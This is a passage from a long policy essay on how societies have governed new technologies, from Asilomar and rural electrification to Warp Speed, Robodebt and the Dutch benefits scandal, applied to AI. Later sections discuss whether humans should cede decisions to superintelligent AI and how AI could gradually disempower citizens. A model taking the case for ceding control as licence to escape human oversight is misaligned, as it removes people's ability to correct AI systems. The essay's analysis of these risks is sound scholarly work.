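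Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines that bound only the researchers it funded. The conference organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Participants decided how to do the research safely, on the assumption that it should go ahead.

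That summer Harvard planned a moderately high-security laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments. The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nun, a doctor, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board spent the autumn questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research continue.

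The board attached conditions that went beyond the federal ones. A city biohazards committee would oversee the work, laboratories would have to monitor whether their organisms escaped or survived, and the rules would cover everyone in Cambridge, including private companies. The council made the board's recommendations law in February 1977. The board thus ended a halt that some councillors wanted to make permanent, and it extended regulation to private companies, which the federal guidelines had not covered.

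The feared accidents never happened, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. This history doesn't show whether Asilomar worked or its precautions were unnecessary. Cambridge's rules evidently didn't keep biotechnology companies away, since many later moved to the city. People often credit the clarity of those rules for attracting them, but the presence of Harvard and MIT probably mattered more.

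### Choosing the cases

Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) draws on several such histories. Her example of political leaders giving a military technology a peaceful purpose is the space race, which produced a treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. She uses the Warnock committee to argue that a varied group of people can set limits the public will accept, and that clear limits can help an industry by making clear what it may do. She uses the early internet to show how engineers, companies and governments can run a network together. She wants politicians to stop treating AI as too technical for them and ordinary people to stop assuming that its direction is already fixed.

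One criticism of this approach is that it picks successes. If a historian studies only technologies that society managed well, almost anything they share will look like a cause of success, even if it was equally common among the failures. Harding partly answers this by including the internet's darker side, especially the growth of surveillance after the September 11 attacks. But a fuller list would include cases where public participation made little difference.

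In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a public debate on genetically modified crops. More than 600 local meetings produced about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to the crops. Critics said the meetings mainly attracted people who already cared about the issue. In March 2004 the government conditionally approved a modified maize, but it stayed out of the fields because the manufacturer decided that growing it under those conditions wouldn't be profitable.

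Comparing Britain's handling of embryos with America's is more useful than adding another example of success. Both countries had a committee, public evidence and the same proposed limit, but Britain also had a government that kept bringing the matter back to Parliament and a regulator to carry out what Parliament decided. This fits Harding's argument, though the comparison covers only two countries, and their politics of abortion are very different.

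### Asking the public about AI

The cheapest way to find out what people want from AI is to ask a large sample. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Surveys like this are good for detecting a mood but less useful for choosing a policy, because answers can depend on how a question is worded. Responses to the 1985 embryo poll shifted by 19 points when the question mentioned genetic disease.

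In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the policy scholar John Nelson argues that opinions about a new technology change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them change slowly. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which over 90% supported free speech, gender equality and physical safety. But he admits that nearly everybody favours fairness in general, and that they agree less once they have to say what is fair. He therefore wants more deliberation, in which people learn about a technology and discuss it before giving a view.

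In 2023, Meta ran a Community Forum on chatbots with Stanford University. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities were willing to let a chatbot use their past conversations, or behave like a human, as long as users knew about it. Meta had not committed to adopting any of the results.

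In the same year Anthropic went further and let the public draft a model's principles. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers merged duplicates, reworded the most widely supported statements and trained a small model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. In tests, the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did as well in language and mathematics. The exercise led to only a small change in what Anthropic released, though that is more than most consultations achieve. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports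 that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses in training a model that it released.

AI companies still write most of the principles for their models themselves. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution, although the public has not ratified it. In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in various countries to judge sample answers, compared their judgements with the Model Spec, and revised some passages.

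Somebody has to interpret the text, whoever writes it. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* that written principles don't specify how a model should apply them in a new situation. An automatic moderator applying a rule against slurs, for instance, can ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Deliberation at least produces reasons that can be applied to new cases, whereas survey answers record what people prefer but not why.

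### How much power each method hands over

Ovadya and colleagues sort these methods by how much power the organisation in charge gives away. Their scale of Democracy Levels borrows from the levels used to describe self-driving cars. The L0 and L3 examples in this table are additions to theirs.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, as the organisation decides alone | A company writes its model's principles |
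| L1 | Gives advice | Anthropic's public principles, Meta's forums |
| L2 | Writes a finished decision, which the organisation can change or veto only by rules set beforehand | Anthropic's exercise, if it had fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the results |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Facebook's user votes, if enough people had taken part |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
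| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | A constitutional order with its own checks |

The levels measure how much power is transferred, and separate questions cover whether the people receiving it are representative and well informed. The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, reaches L4 although it was not designed to represent the public. Its advice on Meta's wider policies is not binding and counts only as L1. Surveys are L1 at best, and only if the company reads them. The Warnock committee and the Cambridge board were also advisory, but they advised elected bodies that could turn the advice into law and that voters could remove.

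A higher level is not always better. In 2009 Facebook promised to obey user votes on changes to its policies if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users, so turnout was under 0.1%, and the company went ahead. A lower threshold would have let a tiny group of enthusiasts bind everybody else. A representative group could decide instead, and the processes that Ovadya and colleagues describe generally choose its members by lot.

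They think the case for giving power away is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when the stakes are high enough to justify it. Users can be left to choose a chatbot's tone, but not how much danger a company may accept before it releases a model, because people who have never used the model share the risk.

### Objections to letting the public decide

Majorities can treat minorities unfairly, and small samples can miss them altogether. A randomly chosen assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population (0.99 to the power of 100). Sciencewise's separate discussions with community groups were a sensible way to address this. Voting rules can also help protect minorities. Polis, the software that Anthropic used, sorts people into groups by how they vote and gives higher scores to statements that every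 group supports, roughly by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement.

Suppose 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one like a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group likes has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.36. This scoring protects minorities that vote differently enough for the software to identify them as a group. It can't replace legal rights, which protect people even when every other group opposes them.

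Another complaint is that the public lacks expertise. A letter writer probably would not have proposed the primitive streak, and the committee needed McLaren for that. But her knowledge of embryos did not give her more authority than the social workers on whether society should permit the research. The Cambridge board suggests that ordinary people can learn enough to question experts usefully, if they have several months and the experts attend. AI is a harder subject in one respect, because its experts still disagree about basic facts, such as how likely people are to lose control of it.

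A consultation can also lend legitimacy to a decision already made. At L1 the company chooses the question, interprets the answer and decides whether to act, so it can ask how a chatbot should behave without ever asking whether to build a more powerful one. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies are closer to the relevant facts than regulators and can act faster, and that their scale of levels lets outsiders expose anyone who overstates how democratic they are. It would help more if companies had to say before a consultation what they would do with the result, and explain afterwards why they rejected any recommendation.

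Finally, AI companies have users in many countries, and a thousand Americans can't speak for them. The Warnock committee faced a similar problem and confined its recommendations to the United Kingdom, reasoning that countries had different moral and legal traditions and should form their own views before seeking a common one. Separate national rules were easy for embryos because embryos stay in the laboratory. A company can also adapt a chatbot's manner to local wishes, and *Positive Alignment* favours many legitimate centres of oversight for that reason. But a company can't adapt its safeguards against biological weapons in the same way, because one lenient country would endanger all the others.

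### Whether people should go on deciding

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

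Anthropic answered that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

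The view that Axios attributed to the employees has a serious argument behind it. If an AI system made better decisions about medicine or the economy, insisting on human judgement would lead to deaths. But "better" depends on the aim, and the Warnock committee and its critics disagreed about the aim. A more intelligent committee would have known more embryology, but it would have had no more right to overrule people who thought the research was wrong. People could still vote to delegate a decision to AI, as they delegate decisions to central banks, provided they kept the power to take it back.

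The slogan of keeping humans in charge also doesn't require democratic control, since the humans could be a company's directors. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is hard to apply to a system that decides who gets parole or a disability benefit, because what the company selling it sees as a task is a government decision to the applicant. Amodei would leave democratic processes to draw such lines. Drawing them for embryos took two years of work by a committee and six more years of argument in Parliament.

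## What happened when governments built or paid for the technology themselves?

Parliament steered embryo research by telling scientists what they could not do. Prohibitions would not have helped an American farmer who wanted electric light in 1930. No law prevented it, but the power companies didn't want to build the line. When a technology fails to reach people, or doesn't exist yet, a government can build it, pay for it or promise to buy it.

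### Power lines to the farm

By 1930, about 85% of nonfarm homes in the United States had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did (Lewis and Severnini, 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*). The power companies blamed the cost of the lines. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. In one industry trial, lines to 359 families lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. Another trial, at Red Wing, Minnesota, was more encouraging because its eight farms used 50% more electricity than the organisers had predicted, though they also had free use of the appliances.

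The Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which President Roosevelt created in May 1935, lent money for rural lines. Its loans ran for 25 years at about 3% interest, compared with the usual 6% (Kitchens and Fishback 2013, *Flip the Switch*). Many private companies didn't apply because they thought the low electricity prices the agency required would be unprofitable. About 90% of the money therefore went to cooperatives, which are non-profit companies owned by their customers. A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line serving about 800 customers, or 3.2 per mile.

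The REA also supplied skills that farmers lacked. Its staff drafted a model law for states that had no legal form for an electric cooperative, and trained the cooperatives' managers and accountants. Its engineers designed lines with poles twice as far apart, which helped cut the cost per mile from $2,000 to $850. Officials explained the scheme at farm meetings. Each farmer risked only a $5 membership fee, but power company representatives sometimes turned up to scare farmers about what they would owe if the cooperative failed.

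Wholesale power made up about three-quarters of a cooperative's costs, so the REA refused to lend if the price was too high for the project to cover its costs. By 1940 its loans had connected more than 956,000 farms, which more than doubled the number with electricity. By 1950 over 90% of farms had electricity, partly because private companies were extending their lines too. Nearly all borrowers repaid their loans in full.

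Lewis and Severnini estimated the benefits by comparing rural counties where a large power plant opened nearby with counties that stayed far from one. Companies chose sites for these plants based on costs and city demand, so the farms' prospects had little influence on who got power first. Electricity raised the value of farmland and houses but had no clear effect on local incomes in the short run. Lewis and Severnini calculate from the land prices that a typical farm would have given up 24% of its annual income to have electricity. About 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions at home. For example, a washing machine saved about nine hours of work a week, a benefit that income statistics don't record.

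Given these figures, it is not obvious why the power companies had held back. In 1990 dollars, access was worth about $2,400 a year to each farm, so three farms on a mile of line together valued it at $7,200 a year, roughly what the REA's cheaper lines cost to build per mile. A company could not have charged every family the most it was willing to pay, and many families needed credit for wiring and appliances, which federal programmes also provided. But the companies also seem to have underestimated demand and kept using an expensive design. The REA succeeded partly because of better engineering, as well as cheap loans.

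Building power lines doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Masselus and colleagues (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households still had no connection, and the others used little electricity and didn't use more over time. Lewis and Severnini suggest that a shortage of credit may partly explain why poor countries have gained less from rural electricity than America did.

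### The Tennessee Valley

American counties that got electricity early had 15% more people by 2000 than similar counties that got it late. Some of those people would otherwise have lived elsewhere, so a local gain can overstate the national gain. The best evidence on this comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest parts of the United States. It built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal, and sold cheap electricity within the region. In the early 1950s the federal subsidy was worth about 10% of an average household's income.

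Congress considered creating authorities like the Tennessee Valley Authority elsewhere but never approved them. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) used the counties those authorities would have covered as a comparison group. The Tennessee Valley gained farm jobs until 1960, then lost all of those gains after the subsidies ended. Its factory jobs continued to grow faster than the comparison group's for another forty years.

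Kline and Moretti then estimated how much of this was a gain to the whole country. Better infrastructure made workers in the valley more productive, which raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%. The valley also benefited from clustering, because factories tend to become more productive when they are near each other and workers can learn from one another. But the places that lost factories to the valley lost this benefit, and Kline and Moretti estimate that the two effects cancelled out. They put the total benefits at $23.8 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion, with the whole surplus coming from the infrastructure. They warn that the result probably depends on conditions in the 1930s.

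A government that pays an AI company to move from one city to another should therefore expect little national benefit, even if the second city gains many jobs. Paying for extra electricity or computing capacity is more promising if companies would not have built it anyway.

### Paying for vaccines before they worked

Dams and power lines were familiar technology, but nobody had a working COVID-19 vaccine when the American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The programme backed six companies, whose vaccines used three different methods of provoking an immune response, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The companies received various combinations of research funding, money for factories and advance purchases, according to the Congressional Research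 Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*.

Companies started manufacturing on a large scale while they were still testing the vaccines, and in some cases the government took the financial risk. A simple calculation shows why a company might not do this alone. Suppose a factory costs K, the vaccine has a probability q of working, and building the factory during the trials makes the vaccine available four months sooner. A company that waits for the results builds only if the vaccine works, so it expects to spend qK. A company that builds early spends K whatever happens. Its extra expected cost is (1 − q)K and its expected gain is qV, where V is the value of having the vaccine four months sooner. Building early is worthwhile if

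V > K(1 − q)/q.

For a $1 billion factory and a 40% chance of success, V has to exceed $1.5 billion. The extra profit from four months of sales might well be less than that, but those four months were worth far more to the public in a pandemic that was killing thousands of Americans a week.

Backing several vaccines also made complete failure less likely. If six vaccines each have an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The real chance was lower because the vaccines targeted the same part of the virus and could have failed together. Choosing different methods reduced that risk.

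Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, after trials found both to be about 95% effective. Production was slower. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. Officials had to solve practical problems, such as getting visas for foreign technicians to install equipment, while army engineers oversaw factory expansions.

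By September 2021 the government had committed at least $29.8 billion to the programme, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). It had contracts for 1.7 billion doses for use at home, about five for every American. Of these, 500 million were for three vaccines that American regulators had still not authorised by January 2022. This was partly because the government had backed several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Poorer countries had to wait, since the United States had donated only 122.7 million doses by the end of September 2021. The flexible contracts that helped the government move quickly also made its spending harder to trace, and GAO found that agencies had not recorded all of it accurately.

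It is uncertain how much time Warp Speed saved. Pfizer had a large advance order from the American government but took none of its money to develop the vaccine, so at least one vaccine might have arrived at about the same time without the rest of the programme. Fewer doses would probably have been ready, though.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips, and the fifth was meant to reason. Its designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For instance, such a computer could infer a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and a set of medical rules. According to *Aim of the Project*, the designers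 planned to combine logic programming with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, and to finish with a prototype.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, as Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. It produced working machines but attracted hardly any customers. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that there was little interest in the software even when the ministry gave it away, and calls the result a disastrous failure.

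*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) objects that the project was meant to do basic research for the world's benefit, not to succeed commercially. By that standard it did better, since it advanced programming methods for parallel computers. But The Asia Business Daily describes a plan to bring the machine to market by 1991, which is hard to reconcile with a purely scientific aim. If the purpose was unclear, it was also hard to judge when the project should change course.

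The engineers were right that AI would need many processors working at once, but wrong about the programs those processors would run. Writing down everything an expert knows as rules was extremely laborious, and the most successful AI systems later learned from examples instead. Ordinary computers were also improving so quickly that there was little time to sell specialised machines. Still, the project cost about one-seventieth of what the American government committed to Warp Speed, and a country can afford a few failures of that size if it learns from them.

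### What the successes had in common

The REA began with a technology that already worked in cities and with families who wanted it. Warp Speed had plenty of demand but less proven technology, since no regulator had approved a vaccine of the type Moderna and Pfizer made. It compensated by backing alternatives and testing them against a clear standard. Merck dropped a vaccine in January 2021 after disappointing results, and the programme carried on with the others. The Fifth Generation project had chosen its main programming method at the start and had no equally clear test for deciding whether to stop.

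These programmes are too few to establish a general rule, and people remember the successes partly because they succeeded. Still, the comparison suggests that a government can safely fund an unproven technology if it can recognise failure and has an alternative. With AI, a government could promise to buy hospital software that meets a published accuracy standard, because testers can measure accuracy, but it could not yet do the same for alignment, which has no such test.

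Success also depended on who ended up owning the technology. Rural families owned the cooperatives that the REA financed, so they didn't have to rely on a power company's goodwill after the loans ran out. Americans got their COVID vaccines free, but the companies kept ownership of the products and most of the knowledge needed to make them.

### What governments now fund in AI

The largest American programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). That would require growth of about 7% a year. This goal is less definite than 300 million doses because scientists have no agreed way to measure their productivity. Counting papers, for instance, would reward a laboratory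 for using AI to write more papers.

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, lists aims ranging from finding the causes of chronic disease to improving the power grid and designing weapons faster. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports that the October awards included $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers.

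Some of this money may come at the expense of other science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees choose which research to fund, instead of scientific reviewers. Thousands of scientists object, while the White House says that the National Science Foundation will still judge proposals on merit. If appointees protected their favourite projects, the government would find it harder to drop the ones that failed.

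The National Science Foundation also helps researchers who can't afford the computing power for AI. In September 2026 it launched a centre to widen their access, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

Switzerland has built a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its weights, training data and methods. Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which few companies have much reason to support.

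These efforts are small compared with what the leading companies spend. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported about $91 billion of capital investment in 2025, and Meta about $72 billion, much of it for data centres. At that rate, Alphabet spends an amount equal to the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in about 20 days. The comparison is rough, because some of Alphabet's investment is unrelated to AI, and Genesis pays for laboratories and data as well as computing.

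Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. The Apertus figure comes from multiplying its 70 billion weights by the roughly 15 trillion pieces of text it was trained on, then by six, the approximate number of calculations that training takes per weight for each piece of text.

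### What a public model can do behind the frontier

A model as small as Apertus won't compete with the best commercial ones at difficult programming or mathematics. It can still be useful where control matters more than ability. A hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company, and researchers can study exactly what went into its training. If a commercial supplier raises its prices or withdraws a product, the government can switch to a public model for simpler work.

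Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues more broadly in *From risk to revolution* (2023) that a government which always buys technology from outside loses the people who understand it, and then becomes even more dependent on its suppliers. In his view, building public AI would reverse this. Governments could also create a market for more trustworthy products by demanding transparency and accuracy when they buy AI. Small countries could pool their efforts, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. He thinks decisions that affect people's lives should be made in public, where voters can hold somebody responsible.

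Togo built a digital cash payment system for a quarter of its population in ten days during the pandemic. This shows what a small government can do with good staff, but it isn't evidence that one could build a frontier model, because sending payments by phone was already a proven technology, as electricity was in 1935.

A public model also has to compete with models that companies give away, many of which are more capable than Apertus. A ministry that only wants a cheap assistant could adapt one of those. It has a stronger case for building its own if it needs to know what the training data contained, or if companies neglect its language. Otherwise the model could end up like the Fifth Generation's free software. Owning a weaker model also wouldn't let a government decide what the leading companies build. It would need other means to do that, such as laws or large purchases.

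### Where the public money goes

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) that public spending on AI can strengthen the companies it is supposed to balance. The paper points out that a few firms dominate chips and cloud computing, so money for public AI tends to flow back to them. Its example is the National Science Foundation's pilot scheme for sharing AI resources, which invited companies to donate computing power for use alongside government supercomputers. Researchers who learn to work on one company's system may stay with it after the donated access runs out.

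The Genesis Mission has a similar arrangement. By July 2026 its consortium included 157 companies, and Microsoft had promised $60 million of support, $40 million of it in computing and AI credits over three years. Burt suspects that Microsoft also wants to improve its chances of winning future business. The credits could still help a scientist who needs them now, but they are a poor substitute for computing power that the public controls.

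The AI Now Institute also asks why AI should come first. Money for educational software could pay for school lunches, and money for medical AI could pay for care at home. Officials who begin a programme by assuming AI is the answer never have to face these questions about aims. Sometimes AI will be the better use of the money, but officials should have to make that case against the alternatives.

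Rural electrification partly answers the worry about enriching the same firms. The REA attached conditions to its loans, and when private companies refused them, it lent to cooperatives instead. The cooperatives still had to buy electricity, often at a price they could not control. If no supplier would sell it cheaply enough, the REA could lend them money to build a generator. Such plants accounted for only about 3.7% of its loans, but the option gave cooperatives an alternative to a bad contract. Public computing centres could give universities and small companies a similar alternative to commercial cloud services. The centres would still have to buy chips, though, and even the supercomputer that trained Apertus runs on Nvidia's.

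## What if the capable state is itself the danger?

The American government used skilled staff, money and legal authority to electrify farms and buy vaccines. A government can use the same resources for a bad aim, or pursue a decent aim in a way that ruins people. States have often done both, and democracies are not exempt. AI may also weaken the citizens, courts and officials who have so far been able to stop such governments.

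### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott studied schemes that governments devised to improve people's lives and that ended in disaster. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that the worst of them needed four conditions at once:

1. The state simplifies society so that officials can see and manage it, for example through censuses, fixed surnames and standard plots of land. Scott called this making society "legible".
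2. Planners are extremely confident that science and expertise can redesign how people live, a belief he called high modernism.
3. An authoritarian government is willing and able to impose the design by force.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

One of his cases is Tanzania in the 1970s. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to live in villages, where the state could give them schools, clinics and clean water. Few moved voluntarily, so in 1973 he made the move compulsory. Officials moved at least five million people, and in some places burned the old houses to stop families going back. The planners liked straight rows of houses along a road, which were easy to reach and count but often far from the fields. They also ignored what farmers knew about their soil. Harvests fell and the country had to import a lot of food, though drought was partly to blame.

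Scott chose the case partly because Nyerere, unlike Stalin, had good intentions. He didn't think that all planning ends this way. A pension office has to identify people in order to pay them, so every welfare state needs some legibility. Scott also picked failures, which gives his book the opposite bias to Harding's histories of well-governed technologies. The eradication of smallpox also relied on standard methods and confident experts, and it was one of the best things governments have ever done.

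Australia and the Netherlands have free elections, independent courts and a critical press, yet both wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of their citizens for money. On Scott's account, countries with these institutions should be fairly safe.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from the tax office, dividing it by 26 and comparing the result with the income the person had reported.

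Suppose a teacher earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. The averaging method assigned her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. The government demanded money back unless she could disprove this with old payslips. Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves, often by asking the employer. Automation raised the caseload from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

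The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, had no legal basis. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued the men for debts.

Several checks failed first. In 2014 the government's own lawyers warned that averaging was probably unlawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year indicated that no new law was needed. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised how the scheme treated people, but did not settle whether it was legal. The royal commission later found that officials had misled him. Also in 2017, members of an administrative tribunal began ruling against the method. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the government didn't appeal, so each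 ruling helped one person and the letters kept going out.

A publicly funded legal aid office finally stopped it by taking test cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That November the government conceded that it could not lawfully rely on averaging. A class action won back the money. In 2022 a new government set up the royal commission that established who had known what.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

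The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them afterwards. If parents had made even a minor mistake, such as failing to pay a small part of the childcare bill themselves, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom the authority judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence couldn't repay in instalments.

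From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for risk, and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but had no information on why they had scored high. The model was only part of the problem, because investigators who suspected one childcare agency of fraud sometimes stopped payments to every family that used it.

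Many families lost their savings or homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

Parliament had passed the strict law, and after a fraud case in 2013 most parties wanted tougher enforcement. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A lawyer inside the tax authority wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors set the memo aside. The ombudsman also criticised the authority that year, with little immediate effect.

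A lawyer for some of the parents kept bringing cases, journalists obtained internal documents, and two members of parliament kept asking questions. One of them, Pieter Omtzigt, belonged to a governing party. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office.

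Neither government was authoritarian as a whole, but people on benefits faced something close to Scott's third and fourth conditions. The state could take their money before they had a hearing, and few of them could afford a lawyer. Mann predicted this when he wrote that officials with more reach would be tempted to use despotic power against marginal groups. Both states had plenty of reach but too little legal judgement, so "more capacity" is too vague a recommendation. Courts, legal aid and parliamentary inquiries, which also need staff and money, were part of the capacity that eventually put things right.

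### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson graph this balance in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, with the power of the state on one axis and the power of society on the other. On their graph, free countries lie in a band that runs diagonally upwards. A state that gets too far ahead of society becomes despotic, and one that falls too far behind can't keep order or protect people from one another. Acemoglu and Robinson call these outcomes the despotic and the absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

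A state can become much more capable without leaving the corridor, as long as people's ability to check it grows too. Robodebt broke that condition on a small scale. The government multiplied the cases it could open, while the number of people who could contest them stayed about the same. But the theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure the corridor's edges in advance, and it is easy to assume afterward that any country that stayed free was inside it.

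In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They expect AGI to affect government at three levels.

The lowest level is the individual official's decision. Most AI in the American government has sorted information or made predictions for a human to use, but AGI could make the decision itself. That might be cheaper and more consistent, but it would also remove the discretion that makes many laws bearable. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police rarely fine those drivers, but they could fine all of them if monitoring cost nothing.

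Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could be kinder than simple automation. American tax officials have audited many poor families partly because the families' returns were simple enough for a basic program to check. A better system could take account of unusual circumstances and also check the complicated returns of the rich. Robodebt supports this to some extent, since any competent clerk would have seen the flaw in the averaging. The Dutch risk model supports it less, because it was more sophisticated than Robodebt's arithmetic and still singled out foreigners.

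Software that makes an agency's routine decisions moves power from front-line staff to whoever designs and controls the system. With AGI, a handful of people could run a department that used to employ thousands. Errors would also be harder to contain, because many agencies using the same model may all make the same mistake at once, and nobody can discipline a model as they would an official.

The third level is democratic feedback, the ways citizens tell the government what to do. Researchers have begun to test "digital twins", models that predict a person's political preferences and might one day vote on that person's behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably delegate to a twin that represented them correctly 99% of the time. But in a country with 50 million voters, a 1% error rate means 500,000 wrong votes. If the errors mostly favoured one party, they could decide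 a close election. Citizens might also stop thinking about politics if twins voted on their behalf.

AI could also leave the state too weak. People and companies could use it to disguise payments, invent identities and carry out so many transactions that regulators lose track of them. Private organisations run largely by AI agents might coordinate people better than public bodies do, and governments would lose authority. A state that weak would struggle to oppress people, but it also couldn't stop a private group from building a weapon. Fear of the state is therefore a poor reason to keep it weak, particularly if a few companies would hold the power instead.

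Bullock and colleagues argue mostly by analogy, and nobody yet knows which failure is more likely. The danger also depends on where a country starts. China is already far from the absent Leviathan, but a government that can't collect taxes or staff its courts has more reason to worry about being bypassed.

### A state that no longer needs its people

The corridor assumes that society has some power of its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask where that power comes from and conclude that much of it comes from being useful. Applied to states, their argument runs as follows:

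1. States have depended on citizens to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the government.
2. This dependence gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights, even when they would have preferred not to.
3. AI could take over much of this work. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and machines could do the jobs of soldiers, police and clerks.
4. States that resist the change would fall behind rivals, so even governments that value their citizens' influence would feel pressure to adopt it.
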